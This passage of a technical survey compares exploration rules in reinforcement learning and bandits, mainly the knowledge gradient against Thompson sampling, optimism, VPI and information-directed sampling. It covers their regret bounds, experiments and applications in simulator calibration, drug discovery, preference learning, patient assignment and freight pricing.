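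If the agent can pick Stay or Work at every step, Stay has an expected regret of 0.115, which is the VPI of Work, and no information gain. Work has an expected regret of 0.315. If q is the probability of choosing Work and g its information gain, the agent minimizes

(0.115 + 0.2q)² / (q · g)

The ratio is smallest at q = 0.115/0.2, or about 0.58. The information gain only scales the ratio, so this probability is the same for any noise level. Russo and Van Roy give an example with one known arm and one uncertain arm. At p = 0.2, KG never tries the uncertain arm, while information-directed sampling tries it a third of the time.

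Randomizing is essential in that example. Suppose a rule depends only on the current belief and doesn't randomize. Once it picks the known arm, the belief stops changing, so it picks that arm forever. If it never picks the known arm, it plays the uncertain arm forever, even when that arm is worse. For some prior, its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of plays.

With the walk included, Stay and Go both have an immediate information gain of zero, so the one-step ratio gives the agent no reason to leave. The agent has to apply the ratio to whole plans. If it compares staying home with going out to work, which have expected regrets of 11.07 and 31.87, it goes out with probability 0.53.

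### How the agent reaches a distant payment

The table gives the probability that a walk straight out from home ends in a reward, in the original process and in a version where the field is ten moves away. In the longer version, the agent can move forward or back at each step and receives no reward on the way.

| Rule | One move away | Ten moves away |
|---|---|---|
| One-step KG | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.0025 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
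| Thompson sampling, new draw at every step | 0.12 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Thompson sampling, one draw per episode | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Information-directed sampling over whole plans | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Optimism, two standard deviations | 1 | 1 |

Optimism and Thompson sampling work even when the uncertain state is far away, because the agent turns its uncertainty into an imagined reward and then plans as usual. The Bellman equation carries that reward back along the path, so Go becomes attractive even though the agent learns nothing on the way. An ε-greedy agent doesn't plan to reach the field, so its chance of getting there falls by a factor of 20 with each extra move.

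### Exploring when it cannot pay

The optimistic agent and the Thompson agent act on imagined rewards, which don't depend on how useful an observation would be. If the noise in the payments has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, then at a discount factor of 0.99 the plan of going to the field, working n times and then committing is worth less than staying at home, whatever n is. Both agents still set out exactly as before, because their choices depend only on their beliefs about Work.

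Thompson sampling and optimism also explore when no later decision can use what they learn. Suppose the agent can choose Work directly and has one play left. The KG agent picks Stay, while a Thompson agent picks Work 34% of the time and the optimistic agent always does. Each choice of Work loses 0.2 on average.

Some bonuses are worse because they never disappear. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) discusses rewarding an agent for its prediction errors, which treats noise in the environment as if it were a gap in the agent's knowledge. Suppose Work pays 0.5 on average and the agent adds its absolute prediction error to each payment. Even after the agent knows the mean exactly, its error still averages 0.8 because of the noise, so Work appears to be worth 1.3 and the agent never goes home.

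Caron and colleagues prefer bonuses for information gained about the model, which shrink as the agent learns. For Work, the information gain is 0.11 nats for the first payment and 0.005 nats for the 101st. But the gain is the same whether the prior mean is 0.8 or −3. At −3, Work has practically no chance of being worthwhile, so a payment would not change any decision and Work's KG is close to zero. An optimistic or Thompson agent would also leave Work alone, since it ignores actions with no plausible chance of being best.

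That habit can also slow learning. In an example by Russo and Van Roy, one of 100 actions yields 1 and the others yield nothing. An extra action yields a small reward whose size reveals which of the 100 is the winner. The extra action is never the best, so optimistic and Thompson agents never take it. They try the 100 actions one at a time and fail about 50 times on average before finding the winner. A KG agent with enough plays left takes the extra action first, because it raises the expected reward of the next choice from 0.03 to 1.

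### Regret guarantees

Regret over many steps is the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the MDP. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and T the total number of steps. In the following bounds, constants and logarithmic factors are left out:

- UCRL2: H·S·√(A·T)
- UCBVI: √(H·S·A·T) + H²·S²·A + H·√T
- best possible for any algorithm in the worst case: √(H·S·A·T)

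All of these regret bounds grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per step falls to zero. The bound from Azar and colleagues matches the lower bound once T is at least H³S³A, provided S·A is at least H. With 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 20 steps, this requires 32 million steps. At that point, the leading term of their bound is 160,000, or 0.5% of the number of steps, and the UCRL2 bound is about 14 times larger. Such bounds describe long-run learning and are too loose to predict what happens in the first few thousand steps.

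For Thompson sampling, a natural measure is Bayesian regret, which averages over MDPs drawn from the agent's prior. *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers Thompson sampling and an optimistic rule with the same bound for tabular MDPs. The proof divides both the error in a policy's value and the information gained into contributions from individual state-action pairs. An agent can then lose much in an episode only if it also learns much. Russo and Van Roy prove a similar result for information-directed sampling in bandits with K arms and rewards between 0 and 1:

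expected regret ≤ √(½ · K · entropy of the best arm · T)

With ten equally promising arms and 1,000 plays, the regret bound is 107. *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this analysis to MDPs.

Russo and Van Roy write that KG has no general guarantees of this kind. Wang and Powell's bound and the optimality results for KG concern problems where the learner takes measurements before making one final choice.

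In the home-and-field process, with the prior used here, one-step KG and VPI both keep the agent at home forever. If Work yields 1.5, regret grows by 0.5 per step, and averaged over the prior it grows by about 0.115 per step. Neither unmodified rule can therefore have a regret bound that grows more slowly than T in all tabular MDPs. Such a bound would require restricting the MDP or changing the rule, for example by adding random actions.

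An optimal agent that discounts future rewards may abandon a good arm, so growing regret is not always a fault in such an agent. But one-step KG also fails by the discounted standard, because it never tries the more valuable plan of ten payments.

### Recent methods that maximize reward during learning

*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) applies Thompson sampling to action values without a model of the MDP. For each action in the current state, the agent draws a value from a normal distribution centered on its estimate, then takes the action with the highest draw. After n visits, the variance is 64H³/(n + 1). The agent then updates its estimate as in Q-learning.

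As in other forms of Q-learning, the targets are biased early on, so the agent gives the nth observation a weight of (H + 1)/(H + n) instead of 1/n. With H = 10, the hundredth observation gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01, so early targets lose influence faster. Agrawal and colleagues derive this weight from Bayesian updating with an extra term that keeps the posterior wider while the targets are unreliable.

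They prove a regret bound of H²√(SAT), again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The lower bound in their setting is H√(SAT), higher than the lower bound above because rewards and transitions may differ at every step of an episode. An optimistic form of Q-learning from 2021 already matches that lower bound.

The proof requires a lot of randomness. With episodes of ten steps and rewards of at most 1, no return can exceed 10, but the first draws have a standard deviation of 253. The standard deviation falls to 10 after about 640 visits to a state-action pair. In a chain MDP, posterior sampling learned faster than optimistic Q-learning and several randomized methods. However, Agrawal and colleagues used a simpler target in that experiment than in their proof, so the guarantee does not cover the version they tested.

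*Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026) considers problems too large to explore fully. With 1,000 untried arms whose success rates are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a Thompson agent will nearly always draw a value above 0.95 for at least one of them, so it keeps trying new arms even after finding one with a success rate of 0.95. UCB1 tries every arm once before repeating any, so with 1,000 plays it never uses what it has learned.

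Osband's agent normally follows its current best policy. At step t, it gets a chance to explore with probability 100/(100 + t), which gives about 240 chances in the first 1,000 steps. It may then try only actions for which

expected improvement × surprisal ≥ 0.1

Surprisal measures how unlikely the current policy is to choose the action, up to a maximum of 10. An untried arm passes this test only while the best known arm has an estimate below 0.86. Over 1,000 plays, averaged across 100 runs, the agent did about as well as Thompson sampling on bandits with ten arms and much better on bandits with 1,000 arms.

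Osband also tested the rule on Deep Sea, with the same settings as in the bandits. In this grid, a diver must move right at every step to reach the treasure. The rule matched or beat PSRL at every grid size tested, while ε-greedy fell behind quickly as the grid grew. But the MDP version replaces expected improvement with a simpler quantity, the amount by which an action's latest mean-model value exceeds the value of the plan made at the start of the episode.

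This replacement removes the value of uncertainty. In the home-and-field process, Go has a mean-model value of 98.01 and the current plan is worth 100, so the measured improvement is zero and the agent stays. The exact expected improvement would be 11.07. Even after dividing by 100 to match Osband's scale, the product is 1.1, far above the required 0.1. The Deep Sea result may therefore depend on the prior, since an agent whose prior overestimates untried actions explores even when it acts greedily. Osband gives no regret bound for the greedy-policy version and notes that a fixed threshold can stop exploration too early.

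### Recent methods for finding a policy or a model

An agent judged only on its final policy should explore differently from one that minimizes regret. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, explain that low-regret rules avoid actions known to be poor, even when such an action is the only reliable way to reach a state that still needs testing. Wagenmaker and colleagues showed in 2022 that no low-regret rule can identify policies as quickly as possible in every MDP.

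Kone and Jamieson's agent, PIPS, computes the best policy for its estimated MDP, then draws MDPs from a widened posterior until it finds one in which that policy is not optimal. It plans its exploration using a reward for visiting state-action pairs where the two MDPs predict different outcomes. It uses a small share of episodes to explore randomly chosen state-action pairs.

In the home-and-field process, the estimated best policy is to stay. Suppose the challenger has a mean of 1.2 for Work. Each payment then earns an exploration reward of (1.2 − 0.8)²/2 = 0.08 and each step at home earns none, so the agent goes to the field and works. The method favors observations that could change the decision, as KG does, but it doesn't require a single observation to be enough to change it, and it also plans the walk to the field.

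As the allowed error probability δ approaches zero, PIPS needs the smallest possible number of episodes, to leading order in log(1/δ). The theory does not cover its performance at ordinary error levels. Kone and Jamieson compared PIPS with PSRL, with an optimistic method, and with a method that samples action values, in three small MDPs with at least 50 runs each. PIPS had its largest advantage in an MDP where the agent must first take poor actions to learn how to act in states it would otherwise rarely reach.

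Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs*, want accurate transition probabilities for all state-action pairs, whatever the rewards. Their agent rewards itself with Vᵏ, where k (their κ) is at least 1 and V is the remaining posterior variance:

V(s, a) = (1 − Σ p(s′)²) / (n + 1)

Here p(s′) is the predicted probability of each next state and n is the sum of the Dirichlet counts. For the online shop, V is 0.167 with counts of 1, 1 and 1, and falls to 0.125 after one customer adds the product. A higher k concentrates exploration on the least certain pairs. The agent plans in the mean model, with a minimum share of visits for each pair.

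They tested it on discretized versions of Pendulum, Mountain Car and Taxi, with between 100 and 400 states and 20 runs per method. At the largest budgets of 100,000 to 300,000 steps, every tested k from 1 to 100 gave a lower worst-case error than random actions and four other exploration methods. Moderate values of k sometimes did better than 100, perhaps because an agent that goes straight to the least certain pairs neglects others along the way. None of the methods it was compared with used KG, VPI, Thompson sampling or an upper bound on reward.

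The home-and-field process has no uncertain transitions, so this agent would find nothing to learn there. In other MDPs, it may study transitions that a good policy would never use. Russo and Van Roy warn of a similar problem with a recommender that seeks information about all of a customer's tastes. Showing every product is optimal, because the customer then picks their favourite, but the recommender keeps hiding favourites to learn which products the customer likes next best.

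### Direct comparisons with KG and VPI

Russo and Van Roy compared KG with the other rules in a bandit with ten arms, rewards of 0 or 1, uniform priors and 1,000 plays. The table shows regret over at least 1,000 runs. Bayes UCB is an optimistic rule that uses a high quantile of the posterior.

| Rule | Average | Median | Exceeded in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 13.3 | 35.6 |
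| KG* | 18.4 | 8.7 | 46.9 |
| Bayes UCB | 22.8 | 20.1 | 40.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 25.3 | 46.4 |
| KG | 51.0 | 11.9 | 159.0 |
| UCB1 | 130.7 | 131.6 | 154.9 |

In a typical run, KG lost less than half as much as Thompson sampling. Its average loss was higher because it got stuck on a poor arm in some runs. KG*, which also accounts for the value of repeated observations, avoided most of these failures and matched the best rule. Both KG rules had an advantage because they were given the length of the run. Bayes UCB is also optimistic and did well, so UCB1's poor result comes from bounds that are much wider than necessary.

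For MDPs, VPI and Thompson sampling can be compared on the five-state chain. The scores below are average rewards over the first 1,000 steps. The scores for Thompson sampling and the last three methods come from Asmuth and colleagues, who took some from earlier papers. RAM-RMAX is an optimistic method that assumes the maximum reward wherever it has too little data.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| VPI, mixture updating | 1,697 |
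| VPI, moment updating | 1,875 |
| Thompson sampling, Strens's version | 3,158 |
| Greedy choice in the mean model | 3,078 |
| BOSS | 3,003 |
| RAM-RMAX | 2,810 |

Thompson sampling and greedy choice, which does not explore deliberately, both score far higher than VPI. The VPI agents were the model-free ones from 1998, while all the others learned a model, so the gap probably comes mostly from learning a model. Exploration mattered more when the agents knew that each action had the same slip probability in every state. In that case, BOSS scored 3,651 and greedy choice scored 3,257.

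The evidence for KG in MDPs comes mostly from comparisons with ε-greedy choice, which is a weaker competitor than optimism or Thompson sampling. In Rosman and colleagues' wildlife reserve experiment, KG settled on a policy about as quickly as a form of Thompson sampling. But both rules chose among complete stored policies, so neither had to plan how to reach the information.

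## Where the methods have been used

In most published uses of the knowledge gradient (KG), the agent makes a series of separate choices, each of which changes what it knows but not which choices it can make next. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) describes KG as mainly a method for sequential information collection and offline learning. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a list of papers from Powell's research group, has only two entries under "learning in the presence of a physical state", both from Ryzhov and Powell's work on approximate dynamic programming. *Knowledge Gradient*, a 2022 survey, covers applications in materials science, aerospace engineering, medicine and cognitive science.

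### Calibrating a fleet simulator

Schneider National, one of the largest truckload carriers in the United States, had a simulator that assigned almost 7,000 drivers to loads. The company trusted it only if it reproduced past performance, such as how often drivers got home. Analysts adjusted bonuses and penalties inside the simulator until it did. This took one to two weeks, and they had to repeat it every year as the business changed.

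*Simulation Model Calibration with Correlated Knowledge-Gradients* (Frazier, Powell and Simão, 2009) used KG to choose a simulation model's settings. The settings were two bonuses for sending drivers home, one for company employees who drive alone and one for independent contractors, on a grid of about a thousand combinations. The goal was to minimize the sum of squared differences between simulated and historical figures. The method used a joint normal belief about the whole grid, with high correlations between similar settings, so one run gave information about many combinations.

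Each observation took about 12 hours of computing. The simulator was still improving its own decisions during that time, and its output needed about two days to settle. Frazier and colleagues therefore modelled the average output after n iterations as

G + (B − G)e^(−Rn)

where B is the starting level, G the final level and R the speed of convergence. If R is 0.05, the output has covered about 71% of the distance to G after the 25 iterations of one run, and the agent can estimate the rest from the curve. Its prior for R came from earlier runs on 2007 data.

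On data from 2008, the estimated error after three runs was about as low as Schneider had achieved by hand. Those runs took a day and a half, and three more reduced the error to about a third of that level. The agent calibrated the real simulator with real company records, but the paper describes a test, not routine use. The errors are posterior estimates from short runs, and Frazier and colleagues did not compare KG with other automatic methods.

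### Choosing compounds and asking for preferences

Negoescu, Frazier and Powell (2011) used KG to choose the order of experiments in drug discovery. Chemists start with a base compound that has several sites, and at each site they can attach one of several small groups of atoms, called substituents. Each observation is a laboratory test of one compound. According to *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, the agent assumes that each substituent at a given site adds a fixed amount to the compound's performance, and it learns these amounts by linear regression.

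With five sites and ten possible substituents at each, there are 100,000 compounds but only 50 amounts to learn. If the agent's beliefs about the amounts are independent and equally uncertain, its beliefs about two compounds that differ at one site have a correlation of 0.8. Testing one compound can therefore be valuable for what it reveals about compounds nobody has made. The agent will misjudge two substituents that work only in combination, because it assumes that effects add up.

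In preference learning, an observation is a person's answer to the question of which of two options they like better. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, represent the person's hidden utility f by a Gaussian process, which extends joint normal beliefs to a continuous range of options. They assume that people sometimes answer wrongly, most often when the two utilities are close. A single answer makes the posterior non-normal, and earlier researchers had used approximations at this point. Wu and Gardner found an exact formula for the new means. If the person prefers option 1 to option 2, the mean utility of any option x becomes

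m(x) + [φ(t)/Φ(t)] · cov(f(x), d)/√(var(d) + 1)

Here d is the difference in utility between options 1 and 2, and t is the mean of d divided by √(var(d) + 1). The agent then computes KG as usual, by averaging over the two possible answers.

Suppose there are only two options, with independent utilities of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance of d is then 2 and t is 0, so the preferred option's mean rises to 0.798/√3, or about 0.46, which is also the KG of asking. An earlier approximation, EUBO, assumes the answer is always right and uses the expected utility of the better option, which is 0.56 here. Wu and Gardner describe EUBO as a lower bound on the exact KG when answers are noisy, but in this example it is higher than the exact KG.

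The experiments tested the knowledge-gradient (KG) rule on six standard functions with two to seven dimensions, using simulated answers. When 10% of the answers about the best options were wrong, KG beat every competitor on five of the six functions over 100 questions. It remained competitive when 30% were wrong. In a separate test with no wrong answers, EUBO came slightly closer to the best option, with a gap of 0.0182 against KG's 0.0191. KG still modeled the answers as noisy in that test, so it avoided comparing options that were close together. No human users took part, so the experiments do not show how well the assumed pattern of errors matches the errors real users make.

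### A model of how people choose

KG can also serve as a hypothesis about human behaviour. Zhang and Yu (2013), in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, analysed the choices of 451 people at the University of Amsterdam. Each person played 20 four-armed bandit games of 15 plays each. Rewards were 0 or 1, and each arm's success rate stayed fixed during a game.

Zhang and Yu combined several learning models with four choice rules: KG, the optimal policy, ε-greedy, and a rule that stays with an arm after a success and switches after a failure. Their "forgetful" Bayesian learner assumes that an arm's success rate may be redrawn from the prior before each play, so recent results count for more than old ones. The fitted probability of no change was 0.81, as if people expected each rate to change about every five plays.

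Zhang and Yu measured fit by the average probability that a model gave to the person's actual choice. They fitted the models to 19 of each person's games and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this 20 times. KG with the forgetful learner did best. When they fitted parameters separately for each person, ε-greedy came close to KG overall, matching people better than KG early in a game but worse later.

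This measure may favour KG, because it rewards definite predictions. Suppose two models always rate the same arm as the most likely choice, and people choose that arm 70% of the time. A model that gives that arm a probability of 1 scores 0.70. An ε-greedy model that gives it 0.7 and the other three arms 0.1 each scores 0.52, although its probabilities are more accurate. Zhang and Yu list a fitted random element for ε-greedy but none for KG. The evidence for forgetting is stronger, since adding it improved the fit of every choice rule they combined it with.

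### Assigning patients and pricing freight

When real patients are involved, each observation is also an outcome that matters. Wang and Powell (2016), in *An optimal learning method for developing personalized treatment regimes*, studied an agent that assigns each knee-replacement patient to one of 20 physicians. They used records of 212 episodes of care and counted an episode as a success if the cost after the operation was below $4,937, regardless of how well the patient recovered. Two-thirds of the episodes met this limit.

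The records contained more than 1,700 diagnosis and procedure codes. Wang and Powell grouped diagnoses that tended to occur together and kept 31 features that helped predict success. The agent used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a normally distributed belief about each weight. It scored each physician by the predicted chance of success plus a multiple of the knowledge gradient.

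Wang and Powell tested the agent in simulation, generating outcomes from a logistic model because the records show only what happened with each patient's actual physician. Over 500 runs, the best version of KG improved the success rate by around 25% compared with random assignment. Always choosing the physician who currently looked best also did well.

The best version calculated KG with every standard deviation halved. This adjustment discourages exploration, so the result suggests that the ordinary KG rule explored too much here. For Work in the home-and-field process, the same change would cut KG from 0.0227 to about 0.000008. Wang and Powell compare the adjustment to KG*, although KG* encourages exploration.

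Greedy choice probably succeeded because the patients differed. Wang, Do Nascimento and Powell (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets*, analyse the effect of such variation for a freight broker, who quotes a price for each load and earns money only if both the shipper and the carrier accept. Two models of their behaviour may predict the same response at one price. If that price also looks the most profitable, an agent can keep quoting it without learning which model is right, just as a greedy agent can settle on a decoy. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen to a KG agent when all loads are alike. When loads vary at random, the models predict different responses at the best-looking price for some of them, and the agent eventually identifies the correct model if it is among the candidates.

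Their agent chose among 80 prices of up to $4 a mile. It kept five candidate models, each with more than 400 coefficients, and periodically replaced them with ones fitted to random resamples of its data. Each observation cost the revenue a better price would have earned. The tests used loads from a real brokerage and simulated responses. Over the first 3,000 loads, KG had lower average regret across 20 runs than three alternatives: the same agent without exploration, a rule that quoted the historical average price, and the common practice of re-estimating a model at intervals.

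Wang and colleagues warn that such a test may be too optimistic because the responses come from the same kind of model that the agent assumes. The physician experiment has the same weakness. Freight also has a physical state: an accepted load moves a truck and changes which loads the carrier can take next. The KG formula omits this state and values a quote only by its expected revenue and what the response reveals about prices. For more realistic tests, Wang and colleagues built a fleet simulator in which a carrier's acceptance depends on where its drivers are likely to be.

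### Decisions that change what the agent can observe

Some laboratory work is closer to an MDP. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* describes a materials experiment in which the researcher first fixes a size and shape and then tests different densities in batches. The first choice has to account for the experiments that follow.

Two routing problems show more clearly what difference a physical state makes. Ryzhov and Powell (2011) used KG for an agent that can measure the cost of any link before it chooses a path. In *Bayesian Graph Traversal* (Caballero, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025), a traveller can observe only the links and places it passes. It earns a reward the first time it visits a place and incurs a cost every time it uses a link. Its beliefs about rewards and costs are Gaussian processes based on known features, such as the distance between places.

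The case study is a simulated police drone that explores three buildings during a hostage situation. Rewards represent useful information and costs represent the risk of detection. None of the rules uses KG or VPI. The table shows each rule's total reward minus costs, with its default setting and with the best of the settings tried.

| Rule | Default | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Best next place | 127 | 127 |
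| Best next place, with a bonus for uncertainty | 127 | 162 |
| Best path of a few moves, with a bonus for uncertainty | 129 | 136 |
| Best complete route at current mean estimates | 173 | 208 |

The most successful rule is certainty equivalence, which gives information no value. The home-and-field agent never leaves home under this rule, but the drone keeps moving because it can collect each reward only once. It has to visit new places to earn more, and it learns about them on the way.

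Planning ahead also matters when the best route passes through a place the traveller has already visited. In a five-place example, the clairvoyant's route makes a short trip from the start, returns, and then goes to the other places. Under a rule that considers only the next move, returning carries a penalty and brings no reward or information. One-step KG has the same difficulty in Go.

On 270 random networks, planning complete routes earned 21% to 100% more than choosing the best next place, depending on the type of network. These figures use the best setting for each type, and no rule was best everywhere. Caballero and colleagues also gave every agent the true average reward and cost as its prior means, which real travellers would rarely know.

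Two papers address the value of information in processes with a state more directly. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) considers a robot whose path determines both what it observes and which hazards it may run into. It defines the value of a path's information as the expected reduction in uncertainty about the hazards, whether or not this would change the robot's plans. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) is closer to Howard's definition. It uses Q-learning on stored histories to estimate action values, then measures how much the achievable reward changes when a piece of information becomes available for the decision.

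### When the calculation is worth its cost

In all the proposed applications of KG, observations are slow, laborious or risky. A simulator run takes half a day, a drug test requires laboratory work, and a poor choice of physician affects a patient. Computing KG adds little time or effort by comparison. Frazier and colleagues recommend simpler methods when observations are easy to obtain, and Wang and Powell note that Thompson sampling suits internet applications that need many fast decisions.

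Informative priors also help because the agent can make only a few observations. The fleet simulator is the clearest example. The agent learned from the previous year's data how quickly the output usually settles, and the assumption that similar settings give similar results let it search a thousand combinations of settings in three to six runs. In the physician experiment, the agent started without useful knowledge of the true weights, and KG's advantage over greedy choice was much less clear.

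Some applications have few alternatives, such as 20 physicians or 80 freight prices. Drug discovery has many, so the agent depends on having few unknown quantities, and it keeps them few by assuming that the effects of substituents add up. The fleet simulator had only two bonuses to set. With ten possible values for each, five bonuses would give 100,000 combinations, and Frazier and colleagues warn that a grid becomes difficult to use beyond about five parameters.
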